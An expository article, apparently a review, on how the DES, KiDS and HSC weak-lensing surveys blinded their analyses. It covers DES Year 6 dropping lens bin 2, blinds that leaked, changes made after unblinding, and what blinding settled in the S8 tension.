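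DES used the nuisance parameters to narrow the search. It models the uncertainty in a bin's redshifts by starting with an average distribution and adding a few patterns of variation, each multiplied by an adjustable amplitude. Each amplitude has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fit keeps it within ±3. For lens bin 2, the amplitude of the main pattern had moved close to the upper limit. This removed most of a small group of galaxies at a redshift of about 0.25 from the modeled distribution and raised the bin's average redshift. A magnification parameter for lens bin 6 had also moved away from its prior, but less severely.

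Lens bin 2 covers estimated redshifts from 0.40 to 0.55, according to the companion paper on position–shear correlations, *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026). The bin contains about 1.3 million of the 9.2 million lens galaxies.

### The search for a cause

Abbott and colleagues first checked whether they had underestimated the redshift uncertainty. DES estimates redshifts from its galaxies' colours and from how strongly they cluster with galaxies that have spectroscopic redshifts. Widening the priors on errors in the clustering method left the redshift distribution of bin 2 unchanged. Using only colours produced a similar discrepancy, so the clustering information was not the cause.

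They also tripled the widths of the priors on the redshift amplitudes of bin 2 and the magnification parameter of bin 6. ΔPPD for the full data set rose to 0.01, right at the threshold. But the fitted redshifts for bin 2 now differed by more than 5σ from those in the original fit, so the wider priors had accommodated the problem without explaining it.

The patterns of variation were new in Year 6 and might have excluded the true redshift distribution. The team therefore returned to the Year 3 method, which shifts the average distribution to higher or lower redshift and stretches or compresses it. The tests still failed, with a ΔPPD of 0.007, so the new patterns were not the cause. The fit moved the mean redshift of bin 2 by about 0.015, or 2σ, and compressed the distribution to about 80 per cent of its width, which disagrees with the calibration at 5σ.

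The covariance matrix was a more plausible cause, because a change of a few per cent in its overall size can raise ΔPPD from 0.001 to 0.01. The team knew of two small inconsistencies between the matrix and the model. The matrix used an older formula for the clustering of matter, which changed some of its diagonal entries by up to 2.5 per cent, and it left out intrinsic alignments. Abbott and colleagues judged both effects negligible. After unblinding, they calculated a fuller matrix, and using it did not noticeably change the parameters.

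The fit to all the data had a χ² of 737 with 645 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.007. If every entry of the covariance matrix were 1 per cent larger, χ² would fall to about 730 and the p-value would rise to about 0.011, enough to cross the threshold. The value of 0.006 for the full data set is therefore fairly weak evidence of a fault. The strained redshifts of bin 2 and the near-zero value for the position–shear prediction are much harder to attribute to a small error in the matrix.

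The remaining possible cause was magnification. Lensing makes distant galaxies look brighter and spreads them over a larger area of sky, which changes how many of them a survey counts. The team had relaxed the bin 6 magnification prior only in a run that also relaxed the bin 2 redshifts, so it could not separate the two effects. It then restored the original magnification prior and removed lens bin 2 from the data, and ΔPPD rose to 0.059. The magnification parameter still disagreed with its prior, but the data could pass the test without a change to that prior.

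### Dropping the bin

The investigation covered most of the pipeline and took three rounds of blind fits, but it found no cause. Abbott and colleagues suspect an unknown systematic error. In this redshift range, a galaxy's main spectral features pass from one DES filter to the next, and galaxies at different redshifts can have the same colours. The survey also uses estimated redshifts to select its lens galaxies, which can make such errors worse. The team removed every correlation involving lens bin 2, which left 602 data points in the main analysis. That analysis then met all its criteria, and the team revealed the parameters.

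After unblinding, Abbott and colleagues put the bin back to test its effect. Ωm rose from 0.333 to 0.344 and σ8 fell from 0.751 to 0.737, shifts of about 0.4σ. The two changes nearly cancel in S8, which moved by 0.12σ. Adding the bin improved the joint precision on Ωm and σ8 by just under 10 per cent.

Even when all the data are sound, adding more typically shifts a parameter by about the square root of the difference between its old and new squared error bars. This is roughly 0.007 for Ωm and 0.012 for σ8, so shifts of 0.011 and 0.014 are unremarkable. The estimate is crude because the published error bars are rounded, but it gives no sign that bin 2 moved the cosmological parameters far from the values inferred from the other data.

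### Was this a choice made after the fact?

Abbott and colleagues write that a detailed plan, prepared in advance, "prevented any post hoc decisions". This claim is largely convincing for S8. The team had written its thresholds beforehand and decided to drop the bin while the parameter values were hidden, so it could not have chosen the option whose S8 it preferred. S8 also turned out to be almost the same with or without the bin.

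The blinding was weaker by this point, though, because the analysts had the true correlations and the Year 3 results were public. There is no evidence that anyone used these to guess S8, and it would have been much harder to guess how removing one lens bin would change it.

That goes too far as a claim about the data. The published criteria state which tests the analysis has to pass, but not what to remove if it fails. The team dropped bin 2 because it had seen that the bin fitted badly. It could instead have kept the bin with wider priors, which would have brought the full data set to the threshold, or published the result with a failed test.

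The later pass, with its new value of 0.059, is also less convincing than it would have been if the team had planned from the beginning to leave out bin 2. The team dropped the worst bin, and removing the worst part of any data set improves the fit. Dropping bin 2 lowered χ² by 83 and removed about 57 degrees of freedom. Noise alone would make a given set of 57 points fit that badly about once in 75 cases. With six bins to choose from, at least one would look that bad about once in 13 cases. This rough calculation treats the bins as independent, but it suggests that the poor fit alone was not strong evidence against bin 2. The case for a real fault again rests mainly on the strained redshifts and the failed position–shear prediction.

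A team that removes badly fitting data could remove a discovery. Doux and colleagues think their tests are unlikely to push an analysis towards ΛCDM, because goodness-of-fit tests on so many data points barely respond to a modest change in the cosmological model. To cause the bad fit, a new physical effect would also have to appear mainly in one narrow range of lens redshifts and look like a redshift error there. An undiscovered fault in the data is a more likely explanation for it.

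The nonlinear analysis is harder to defend. Even without bin 2, the prediction of the position–shear correlation gave 0.004, below the threshold. Abbott and colleagues describe this as a narrow miss, but their list of criteria exempts only the position–position prediction. Doux and colleagues write that the team did not treat low values of the position–shear test as a reason to stop, citing the same drift of poorly constrained parameters. But they also explain that the drift should affect this test less. In their simulations with the nonlinear model, it also responded more strongly to the deliberate fault than any other test did, so a low value could be a real warning.

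This failure has little effect on the headline result, because the nonlinear model was not the main analysis and gives the same S8 as the linear one. But only the linear analysis passed all its tests. Readers also have to partly trust the reported order of events, because Doux and colleagues published the simulations behind the exemption in October 2026, nine months after the main result. Future surveys could reduce the need for trust by publishing the plan before the last fits, with a rule for what to do if one bin fails and nobody can find the cause.

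## How do blinds leak, and what is changed after unblinding?

An analysis is supposed to be finished before the survey team unblinds it, but some blinds have leaked early and some analyses have changed after unblinding. DES, for example, removed two of the six redshift bins in its main lens sample after unblinding its Year 3 analysis. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* states that the current generation of lensing surveys made minimal or no changes to their analyses after unblinding. The surveys' own records support this for the effect on S8, which hardly moved in the cases where a team reported the effect of a late change, but not for the changes to the analyses themselves.

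### A calibration that cancelled the blind

The hidden factor in the DES Year 1 galaxy shapes lay between 0.9 and 1.1, so it could have moved S8 by about 0.08 in either direction. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), the paper on the shape catalogues, reports that the calibration undid most of this shift, because the team applied it after the blinding factor instead of before it for both of the programs that measured shapes.

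Suppose the hidden factor is 1.08 and the measured ellipticities understate the shear by 5 per cent, so that a true shear of 0.0100 appears as 0.0095. In the correct order, calibration first restores it to 0.0100 and the blind then raises it to 0.0108. In the wrong order, the blind comes first and turns 0.0095 into 0.01026. One of the programs, IM3SHAPE, takes its calibration from simulated images, and the team had blinded the simulated galaxies with the same factor. A simulated shear of 0.0100 would therefore also come out as 0.01026, making the measurements look 2.6 per cent too high. Calibration would then divide the real shear by 1.026, which returns it to 0.0100 and removes the blind.

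The other program, metacalibration, adds a small known shear to the real images and measures how much the ellipticities change. The blind increased this change too, so its effect cancelled in the same way. The cancellation was not exact because the blind rescaled elongated galaxies less than round ones.

The usual tests could not reveal the error, because a catalogue whose blinding has failed is still a sound catalogue and passes its null tests. The two catalogues also agreed with each other, because both contained the same error. It emerged during the cosmological analysis, after the team had frozen the catalogues. Those who knew did not tell the full analysis team, so most members remained effectively blind.

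As a second safeguard, DES hid the true parameter values from the analysts. The companion paper on cosmic shear, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017), adds that they did not compare the correlation functions or the parameters with theory until the shape catalogues and priors were final. The shape team concludes that the slip could not have caused any experimenter bias. This is a little too strong, since a few people knew about the slip, and anyone who measured the shear correlations saw nearly the true strength of the signal. But they would have found it hard to steer the result without a theoretical curve or a parameter value to compare the signal with.

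For the next analysis, the team checked that metacalibration did not absorb the blinding factor again, according to the shape-catalogue paper in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*.

### Recognizing the true copy

The KiDS-1000 team blinded its analysis of about 1,000 square degrees of sky by using three versions of the shape catalogue, only one of them real. It could not usefully shift the data vector for its joint analysis of lensing and clustering, because the clustering results came from the BOSS survey and were already public. *KiDS-1000 catalogue* (2020) reports that one author, Kannawadi, unavoidably learned which version was real.

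The team had removed galaxies whose redshifts it could not calibrate reliably, so Kannawadi had to recalculate the shape calibration for the rest. KiDS had already published an unblinded version of this calibration for its previous data release, and comparing the two was enough to identify the true catalogue. The rest of the team was not told, but according to *KiDS-1000 Cosmology*, two more authors, Wright and Heymans, came to suspect which catalogue was true from the catalogues' statistics.

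The catalogue's null tests led to the same conclusions in all three versions, so knowing which version was true would not have helped anyone bias the tests. The calibration is more sensitive because it directly affects S8. Removing the galaxies changed the calibration by 0.008 in two of the five redshift bins and negligibly in the other three. Even if all five bins had changed by 0.008, S8 would have moved by only about 0.006, roughly a quarter of its error bar.

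A blind may also end early because another team lifts it. DES Year 1 used the same hidden shape factor for its other lensing studies and revealed it when the main cosmological analysis unblinded. The team measuring galaxy cluster masses, in *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2018), had made only its first measurements by then. It relied on a second blind, which altered the parameter samples from its fits so that nobody could compare its masses with published estimates. A similar problem had led Hildebrandt and colleagues to hide redshifts instead of shapes, and is why HSC gives each team its own offsets.

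In all these cases, the analysts learned something through routine work, without trying to break the blind. Encrypting the true data would not have prevented any of these leaks. A team needs to check which quantities its calibration will cancel and which of its intermediate numbers are already published.

### Changes that the plan required

Some work has to wait until after unblinding. A covariance matrix depends on the cosmological parameters and the galaxy bias, which a team does not know until it has fitted the data. KiDS-1000 and DES Year 3 therefore planned to update their matrices after unblinding. DES would recalculate the matrix at the best fit, repeat its final fits, and then recalculate the matrix again to check that the results had settled. DESI also refined its covariance matrix after unblinding its second data release.

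A team has little freedom in this kind of update if it fixed the recipe beforehand. If it decides on a refinement only after seeing the result, readers need to know why and how much the result shifted. Even a planned update can change whether the data pass their tests, as happened in DES Year 3.

### What DES Year 3 changed, and when

DES prepared two samples of lens galaxies for Year 3. redMaGiC contained 2.6 million luminous red galaxies with relatively precise redshifts, and MagLim contained 10.7 million galaxies selected by brightness. Fewer than 20 per cent of the galaxies overlap, so comparing the samples can expose faults in the selection. The main 3×2pt paper in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* gives the order of events.

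The team unblinded redMaGiC first, after it had passed all the required tests. Further tests showed that these galaxies clustered too strongly for the amount of lensing around them. To measure the mismatch, the team multiplied the predicted position–shear correlation by a factor X_lens, which should equal 1. The fit gave 0.877, almost five error bars below 1. Letting X_lens vary lowered χ² by 25, compared with 7 when w was allowed to vary. The mismatch had a negligible effect on S8 in ΛCDM but a large effect on w.

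While the MagLim results were still hidden, the team decided to make MagLim its main sample if it showed no sign of the same fault. The team checked and found none, then unblinded MagLim and updated the covariance matrix as planned. The update cut the matrix's galaxy clustering entries by almost half, so the same mismatch between data and model added about 1.8 times as much to χ².

With the new matrix, χ² was about 100 too high. The p-value for the fit with all six bins was about 0.0005, below the agreed limit of 0.01, and letting w vary did not help. X_lens approached 0.55 in the most distant bin. The team removed the two most distant bins, and the joint fit then had a p-value of 0.04. The table lists the changes and which results the team knew when it made each one.

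| Change | redMaGiC results | MagLim results | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagLim chosen as the main sample, on condition that it lacked the fault | Known | Hidden | Both samples give consistent parameters in ΛCDM |
| New corrections for uneven observing conditions, with an extra covariance term | Known | Hidden | redMaGiC results consistent with those from the original corrections |
| MagLim covariance matrix recalculated | Known | Known | Revealed the poor fit |
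| Two most distant MagLim bins removed | Known | Known | Shift of 0.78σ in the Ωm–S8 plane, almost all in Ωm |
| Looser selection of red galaxies, after first submission of the paper | Known | Known | X_lens consistent with 1, no significant change in the parameters |

The first two decisions came before MagLim's unblinding, but they were not fully blind. Both lens samples use the same source galaxies, so anyone who knew the redMaGiC value of S8 could expect something similar from MagLim. However, the team chose between the samples using X_lens rather than S8, and the two samples agree on S8 anyway. The choice matters more for w, because the fault in redMaGiC shifts the inferred w substantially.

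Removing the two bins is the clearest example of a choice made after seeing the result. The team writes that it would "almost surely" have made the same cut before unblinding if the first covariance matrix had not hidden the problem. This is plausible, because the team had agreed in advance to look for faults if neither ΛCDM nor a constant w could fit the data, and dark energy can't easily explain lensing at roughly half the expected strength. But it had not specified the remedy in advance. The same was true in Year 6, when it dropped lens bin 2 while the parameters were still hidden.

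The shift was almost entirely towards higher Ωm, so the cut had little effect on the published S8 of 0.776 ± 0.017 and more on the published Ωm of 0.339. The evidence that the two bins were faulty is their poor fit. The shift alone does not prove it, because the team reports shifts of similar size when it removed other parts of the redshift range.

The original redMaGiC selection required each galaxy's colours to match a model closely. Relaxing this requirement, as in the last row of the table, removed the mismatch. The team suspects that the fault came from an error in the measured colours, possibly from subtracting the sky background, but has not identified a fix in the images.

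### Errors found late

Other late changes were repairs. In the Year 1 cosmic shear analysis, DES made small updates to its priors and fixed bugs in the IM3SHAPE galaxy selection that involved images on an exclusion list. It made these changes after unblinding the shapes but before unblinding the parameter values, and they did not affect the final results. Changes to the covariance matrix had a larger effect, significantly improving a χ² that had initially been large. A correction that improves a bad fit deserves extra scrutiny and should be justified on grounds other than the improvement.

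A separate analysis of the same survey, *Monte Carlo Control Loops for cosmic shear cosmology with DES Year 1* (2019), also found two minor mistakes in its covariance matrix after unblinding. One was in how the team subtracted the average from its lensing maps, and the other was in how it rotated the shear. The blind changed only the measured shear power spectrum, raising or lowering it by up to 20 per cent and tilting it by a hidden amount, so it did not prevent the team from finding these mistakes earlier.

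After unblinding in Year 6, Abbott and colleagues updated the covariance matrix and corrected a coding error, which shifted the results by less than 0.02σ. For S8, whose error bar is 0.012, this is less than 0.0003, so small that it would be hard to suspect a motive behind the changes.

*A Full wCDM Analysis of KiDS-1000 Weak Lensing Maps using Deep Learning* (2022) extracts information from shear maps with a neural network. Before unblinding, the team required the network's results to be consistent with those from an ordinary power spectrum and robust to the settings of the simulations. The team did not change the pipeline after unblinding, but it ran an additional analysis with one setting of its inference method altered. It chose to do this after seeing the original result, but readers can discount the additional analysis and use the result from the frozen pipeline.

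### A supernova calibration that blinding did not catch

The most consequential correction concerns dark energy rather than S8. In 2024, DES published a blinded analysis of supernovae from all five years of its search. Combined with CMB data and DESI's BAO measurements, these supernovae became part of the evidence that dark energy changes with time.

The analysis compares distant supernovae from DES with nearby ones that other telescopes observed. Their relative brightness gives their relative distance, so the telescopes must share an accurate brightness scale. If one telescope's scale is off by 0.01 magnitudes, the distances from it are off by about 0.5 per cent. A brightness offset between the nearby and distant supernovae distorts the inferred expansion history, and part of that distortion can look like a change in dark energy.

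In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025), DES recalibrated the sample, using new observations of white dwarf stars to cross-calibrate the telescopes. It also retrained the model of how supernovae brighten and fade, and corrected a numerical approximation in the treatment of dust. The new version, DES-Dovekie, gives Ωm = 0.330 in ΛCDM, down from 0.352, which makes the supernovae more consistent with the CMB and BAO data. The error bars on Ωm, w0 and wa shrank by about 10 per cent.

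When the team combined the new supernova distances with the CMB and BAO data, w0 moved closer to −1 and wa slightly closer to 0, the values for a cosmological constant. The evidence for evolving dark energy fell from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. For Gaussian errors, the probability of a deviation that large arising by chance rose from about 1 in 37,000 to about 1 in 700.

For a constant w, the team reports that the shift lies within the calibration uncertainty it had already included. The original error bars therefore allowed for a problem of this kind, and the recalibration is not evidence that the first team was careless or biased. It does show that blinding gives little protection against a calibration error nobody has noticed, because adding a secret offset to w0 and wa hides the answer but leaves the error in the distances unchanged. Blinding can stop analysts from adjusting a calibration until they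 like the result, but they need better observations or an independent analysis to find out that the calibration is wrong.

The people who corrected the sample knew the published result and its importance. The correction moved the result towards the standard model, the direction many cosmologists would have expected. The white dwarf observations provide a reason for the change that does not depend on dark energy, which makes a biased correction less likely. But the corrected value is still less protected against bias than a first result from a frozen pipeline.

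### What readers can judge from a list of changes

When a survey has several levels of blinding, "after unblinding" is too vague for judging a late change. DES changed its Year 1 priors when the true shapes were visible but the parameters were hidden, and it removed the distant Year 3 bins when it could see everything. A useful record includes what the analysts knew at the time, why they made the change, and how it affected each parameter. With this information, a reader can accept the Year 3 value of S8 with little hesitation, be more cautious about Ωm, and see that the published p-value of 0.04 was not an ordinary pass.

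A list of changes made after unblinding leaves out the errors a team never looked for. If the team looks for errors only when it dislikes its result, the list will be biased even if every change on it is a valid correction. It therefore helps to know what prompted the search. In DES Year 3, it was failed consistency tests and a high χ², which is more reassuring than if it had been an unwelcome S8.

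A rule against all changes after unblinding would remove this source of bias, but it would do more harm than good. It would have forced DES to publish a Year 3 fit with a p-value of 0.0005 as its main result and to leave the supernova calibration uncorrected. Teams would also have less reason to keep checking their work after unblinding, when some faults are easier to find. The *KiDS-Legacy* team, for example, could not freely compare its new galaxy shapes with the old ones while it was blind.

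It would be better to publish the frozen result next to the corrected one and label the later work as post-blind, as MacCoun recommends. Teams can also decide in advance how large a supposedly harmless change may be. For example, in the cluster analysis in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results*, the analysts required that S8 and Ωm move by no more than 0.3σ when they corrected the cluster positions for uneven observing conditions. They expected almost no effect because most of their signal came from correlating clusters with galaxies and with lensing, not with other clusters. If a team sets a similar limit for corrections made after unblinding, a larger shift will show that the correction had more effect than expected.

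## What did blinding settle in the S8 dispute?

Between 2016 and 2023, the KiDS, DES and HSC teams analysed their lensing data blind, and all of them found less clustering than expected from the CMB. The completed KiDS survey now agrees with the CMB to within about 1σ, while the final DES value is still low. Blinding makes it unlikely that either team adjusted its analysis to get a preferred result, but it could not prevent errors in calibration and theory, which can shift S8 by as much as the disagreement.

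### A run of low values

The table lists the main results. Most of the values up to 2023 appear in a review of the dispute, *Status of the S8 Tension*, by Pantos and Perivolaropoulos (2026). The last column compares each value with the same CMB result, S8 = 0.836 (+0.012, −0.013). Abbott and colleagues obtained this value for the DES Year 6 analysis by combining data from Planck and the ground-based Atacama Cosmology Telescope and South Pole Telescope.

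| Result | Year | S8 | Gap below the combined CMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| KiDS-450, shear | 2017 | 0.745 ± 0.039 | 2.2σ |
| DES Year 1, 3×2pt | 2018 | 0.773 (+0.026, −0.020) | 2.2σ |
| KiDS-1000, shear | 2021 | 0.759 (+0.024, −0.021) | 2.8σ |
| DES Year 3, 3×2pt | 2022 | 0.776 ± 0.017 | 2.8σ |
| HSC Year 3, shear power spectra | 2023 | 0.776 (+0.032, −0.033) | 1.7σ |
| HSC Year 3, shear correlation functions | 2023 | 0.769 (+0.031, −0.034) | 2.0σ |
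| KiDS-Legacy, shear | 2025 | 0.815 (+0.016, −0.021) | 1.0σ |
| DES Year 6, 3×2pt | 2026 | 0.789 ± 0.012 | 2.7σ |

The gaps are simple estimates for S8 alone, calculated using the side of any asymmetric error bar that faces the CMB value. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos use the other side of the lensing error bar and get 3.1σ for KiDS-1000 and 0.9σ for KiDS-Legacy.

The teams originally compared their results with Planck alone. The S8 value from KiDS-450 was 2.3σ below Planck's 2015 value, that from KiDS-1000 was about 3σ below the 2018 value, and that from HSC Year 3 was about 2σ below. For DES Year 3, the review gives a 2.6σ difference in S8. The DES Year 1 team considered its result statistically consistent with Planck, although its S8 was lower.

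The table gives the Year 1 value that DES published at the time. Abbott and colleagues list a lower value, 0.747, in their Year 6 paper. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos describe the lower value as the result of a reanalysis with the Year 6 pipeline, but Abbott and colleagues state that they reanalysed every result in their list except those from Years 1 and 3.

### Why agreement between blinded teams counted

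No single result before 2025 was strong enough to overturn ΛCDM. The argument for new physics rested on different teams, with different telescopes and software, repeatedly finding low values of S8. The *KiDS-Legacy* team knew of only one earlier shear measurement, from the Deep Lens Survey, that gave a higher value than Planck's, and it was only very slightly higher.

A rough average of the KiDS-1000, DES Year 3 and HSC Year 3 values of S8, weighted by their errors, is 0.771 ± 0.013. If the three surveys were independent, this average would be about 3.6σ below the combined CMB value, although no single survey is more than 2.8σ below it.

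This calculation is informative only if the earlier results did not influence the later teams. Without a blind, a team could have stopped looking for errors once its S8 agreed with KiDS-450, or with Planck. Some of the blinds were weak or partly failed, as in DES Year 1, but no known leak would have let a whole team tune its S8 to a published value.

Independence also requires that the teams not make the same mistakes, and blinding cannot ensure this. Both KiDS and DES calibrate their redshifts partly with galaxies in the COSMOS field, a small, intensively observed patch of sky. Several analyses, including the DES Year 3 shear analysis and HSC's first-year analysis, used the same formula, HALOFIT, to calculate how matter clusters on small scales. An error in a shared input would move several blinded results in the same direction, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

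### The challenge to KiDS-450

Efstathiou and Lemos (2018) questioned the first of these results in *Statistical inconsistencies in the KiDS-450 data set*. They divided the published data in various ways and found that some parts disagreed with others by 2.2σ to 3.5σ. They did not suggest that the KiDS team had tuned its answer, but they argued that it was premature to treat KiDS as evidence for new physics until these disagreements were understood.

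Members of the KiDS team replied in *A Bayesian quantification of consistency in correlated data sets* (Köhlinger, Joachimi and colleagues, 2019). They split the data by angular scale, redshift slice and type of correlation function. Because two parts of the same survey share some noise, they fitted both parts jointly, with a separate copy of the model's parameters for each, and checked whether the copies agreed. No split produced a disagreement of 3σ or more, and the team concluded that the data had no significant internal tension.

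The two sides differed less than their conclusions suggest. A disagreement of 2.5σ would worry Efstathiou and Lemos but fall within the KiDS team's threshold. Neither side could set its standard blind, since KiDS-450 was already public and known to disagree with Planck.

In *Survey geometry and the internal consistency of recent cosmic shear measurements*, Troxel, Krause and colleagues (2018) showed that the KiDS-450 covariance matrix ignored the survey's edges and gaps, and so understated one source of noise on the largest scales by more than a factor of three. With the corrected matrix, χ² fell from 161 to 121 for 118 degrees of freedom. They also corrected how the matrix allowed for errors in the shape calibration, which brought the clustering amplitude closer to Planck's. The original blind had altered the galaxy shapes and could not have exposed either problem.

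Later KiDS data suggest that Efstathiou and Lemos were right to look at internal consistency. In earlier KiDS analyses, leaving out a single redshift slice could shift the clustering amplitude by up to 1.8σ. In *KiDS-Legacy* the largest such shift is 0.24σ, which the team attributes to better data and redshift calibration. This does not prove that redshift errors caused the inconsistencies in KiDS-450, but it makes the early warning look more reasonable than the reply made it seem.

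### What moved KiDS upwards

KiDS-Legacy raised the survey's S8 from 0.759 to 0.815, about 0.75σ from Planck. The analysis was blind. The false catalogues could differ from the true one by up to 0.04 in S8, so the analysts could have been looking at either 0.775 or 0.815, and the lower value would have continued the earlier tension with Planck.

Before unblinding, the team had decided that a change of this size from earlier KiDS results would be acceptable. The result still surprised them, and they looked for the cause. They reanalysed the KiDS-1000 data with the new methods, and parts of the new data with the old survey's limits, changing a few things at a time. Each version required new redshift distributions, correlation functions, covariance matrices and fits.

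The team measured progress by the remaining disagreement with Planck, expressed in σ. It calculated this from the Hellinger distance, which compares whole probability distributions instead of just their averages and error bars, for both S8 and a similar quantity, Σ8 = σ8(Ωm/0.3)^0.58. The exponent 0.58 suits the KiDS-Legacy data better than the conventional 0.5. The starting point was a 2023 reanalysis of KiDS-1000 with improved galaxy shape measurements. The first row of the table is calculated from the total change the team reports.

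| Version of the analysis | Gap to Planck in Σ8 | Gap to Planck in S8 |
|---|---|---|
| KiDS-1000, 2023 reanalysis | 2.9σ | 2.4σ |
| With the new redshift method | 2.08σ | 1.42σ |
| With the larger calibration sample and new redshift slices | 1.61σ | 1.12σ |
| New images and catalogue, same area of sky | 1.17σ | 0.85σ |
| With a sixth, more distant slice and a new intrinsic alignment model | 1.40σ | 1.00σ |
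| With the new area of sky | 0.73σ | 0.74σ |

The two redshift steps remove 1.3σ of the disagreement in Σ8, which the team describes as roughly two thirds of the total 2.2σ change. KiDS calibrates its redshifts using galaxies that already have spectra, which it observes in the same nine filters as the main survey. The new analysis used about five times as many of these galaxies as KiDS-1000 and tested the method on more realistic simulations.

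The added survey area is the second largest contribution in Σ8, at 0.67σ. KiDS-Legacy covers 34 per cent more area than KiDS-1000, and the new patches contain a stronger signal, which the team treats as statistical noise. The same step accounts for only 0.26σ in S8, so the importance of the new area depends on which parameter is used. The contributions would also have differed somewhat if the team had made the changes in another order.

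The tracing began because the result was unexpected, and it served to explain that result. It could not bias the published value because the team did not change the analysis in response.

Two results give good reason to prefer the new calibration to the old one. The team estimated the redshifts in a second way, from how strongly its galaxies cluster with galaxies of known redshift. Using these estimates changed Σ8 by only 0.01σ, although the error bar grew by 23 per cent. The redshift slices also agree much better than before. The KiDS-1000 value was therefore probably too low, partly by chance and partly because of its redshifts, even though its team had worked blind and its data had passed the agreed tests.

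### Choices that come from a published result

Pantos and Perivolaropoulos point out that the KiDS-Legacy blind had a weakness, because the team reused some methods from KiDS-1000, whose S8 everyone knew. They do not accuse the team of anything improper, and they consider the better calibration enough to explain the rise in S8.

Analysis choices inherited from an earlier data release can weaken a blind because consecutive releases cover much of the same sky. Suppose a team tries two ranges of angular scale on its first data set and gets S8 = 0.76 with one and 0.78 with the other. It has plausible arguments for both but prefers the second partly because the result looks better. If chance fluctuations on small scales caused the difference, the next release will contain many of the same fluctuations, and the second range will again give a higher value than the first. Blinding the new analysis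 does not prevent this, because the team chose the range after seeing the earlier results.

KiDS-Legacy excluded separations below 2 arcminutes, whereas KiDS-1000 had used separations from 0.5 to 300 arcminutes. A joint analysis of DES and KiDS had found that the 2-arcminute limit gave better protection against the uncertain effects of gas. On the original KiDS-1000 data, the change moved S8 by 0.8σ. A shift that large would be a serious concern in KiDS-Legacy, but the team tested the wider range and found a shift of only about 0.1σ. The wider range also failed the test for B modes, which is a reason independent of S8 to exclude the smallest separations.

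The team made other new choices that strongly affected the result. For example, it introduced a model of intrinsic alignments that accounts for the galaxies' masses and types. Returning to the simpler standard model would lower Σ8 from 0.821 to 0.810, so keeping the old choices would not always have moved the result towards Planck.

The same criticism applies to DES. Its Year 6 analysis uses scale cuts similar to those of Year 3 and takes its lens galaxies from an improved version of the MagLim sample, which DES had made its main sample after unblinding the alternative. Any long-running survey will have this problem. A team can reduce it by testing each inherited choice on simulations and by reporting, as KiDS did, how much the result changes without that choice.

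### One DES result, three levels of tension

DES Year 6 gives S8 = 0.789 ± 0.012. Abbott and colleagues report that the DES and combined CMB data sets differ by 2.6σ in S8, 2.2σ in S8 and Ωm together, and 1.8σ over all the parameters of the model.

They differ because a comparison over more parameters has more ways to produce a large difference by chance. A gap of at least 2.6σ in one parameter has a probability of about 0.9 per cent. If the comparison includes a second, equally well measured parameter in which the data agree perfectly, the probability of an overall mismatch at least as large rises to 3.4 per cent, or 2.1σ. With a third such parameter, it is 8 per cent, or about 1.8σ. The real parameters are not this simple, but these results are close to the published values.

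The 2.6σ figure is more relevant to the S8 dispute. Lensing measures S8 more precisely than almost any other parameter, and earlier surveys had singled it out years before DES unblinded its final data, so nobody chose it because it disagreed. The 1.8σ figure is a test of whether ΛCDM as a whole can describe both data sets, and it is well below the 3σ limit above which DES had decided not to combine them.

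The size of the disagreement also depends on which CMB data are used. Across all parameters, the disagreement between DES and Planck alone fell from 1.5σ in Year 3 to 1.0σ in Year 6. It is 1.8σ with the combined CMB data because the two ground-based telescopes reduce the CMB's uncertainty and raise its S8. The Atacama telescope's data give an S8 of 0.875 ± 0.023 when analysed without the rest of Planck's measurements. The reported tension between DES and the CMB therefore grew slightly, even though DES moved closer to Planck.

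The S8 values from KiDS-Legacy (0.815) and DES (0.789) differ by only about 1.1σ, which does not support the review's claim of a significant difference, or "striking bifurcation", between the surveys. If the two results were independent, their weighted average would be 0.797 ± 0.010, still about 2.4σ below the combined CMB value. KiDS-Legacy therefore removes the tension from KiDS but not from lensing as a whole. The two surveys share little sky, but they use common methods, so the average is less certain than its error bar implies.

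### How far the answer moves on the same data

Blinding keeps a team from choosing a method because of the result it gives, but the result still depends on the method. The KiDS-Legacy team summarised its shear data in three ways that weight angular scales differently, and obtained S8 = 0.799, 0.815 and 0.825. Most of this spread comes from the exponent in the definition of S8. Fitting the exponent separately for each method gives 0.813, 0.821 and 0.821. The 0.825 value comes from the correlation functions, which the team trusted least and whose fit only just passed its threshold.

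Pantos and Perivolaropoulos report that Longley and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the public data from DES Year 1, HSC Year 1 and KiDS-1000, using the same priors, intrinsic alignment model and treatment of small scales for all three. Such choices could move S8 by 0.03 to 0.05, more than the present gap between DES and KiDS. For HSC Year 1, S8 rose from 0.780 to 0.812.

In 2023, the DES and KiDS teams analysed the shear data from DES Year 3 and KiDS-1000 together and found S8 = 0.790 (+0.018, −0.014), higher than the 0.759 from KiDS-1000 and the 0.776 from the DES 3×2pt analysis. The review takes this as a sign that consistent choices can raise S8. The 0.8σ shift from the new scale cut supports that interpretation, but the higher joint value does not prove it, because combining data can itself move S8 outside the range of the separate results. In DES Year 6, for example, shear alone gives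 0.783 and the other two correlations give 0.743, but their combination gives 0.789. This can happen because the separate fits give different values for the other parameters, and the combined fit must use the same values for both.

The largest change comes from D'Amico and colleagues (2025), who replaced the theory DES had used for its Year 3 data with an effective field theory. This theory describes the influence of small-scale physics on larger scales with extra terms fitted to the data, rather than calculating the small-scale physics in full. They found S8 = 0.833 ± 0.032, whereas DES had found 0.776 ± 0.017.

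The review puts this difference at 1.6σ, which treats the two results as independent. They share the same galaxies and most of the same noise, so they should differ by less than independent results would. If the second analysis only extracts less information, the typical difference would be about √(0.032² − 0.017²) = 0.027, about half the actual difference. This is good evidence that the choice of theory affects the result, but weaker evidence that the CMB value is right, because the new error bar is so wide that 0.789 is also within 1.4σ.

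In HSC Year 3, as in KiDS, improved redshift calibration removed much of the disagreement with the CMB. The original team had few spectra for its distant galaxies and left the redshifts of its two farthest slices almost free in the fit. Choppin de Janvry and colleagues (2025) calibrated the slices by measuring how strongly their galaxies cluster with DESI galaxies. S8 rose from 0.769 to 0.805, and its uncertainty fell from about 0.033 to 0.018.

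None of these four reanalyses could be fully blind, because they all started from data with a published S8. A team reanalysing such data can still hide the effect of its own changes, as the HSC team that used shear ratios did by mixing its true redshifts with false ones. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos describe no such precaution for any of the four, so their account is no reason to treat these values as blind.

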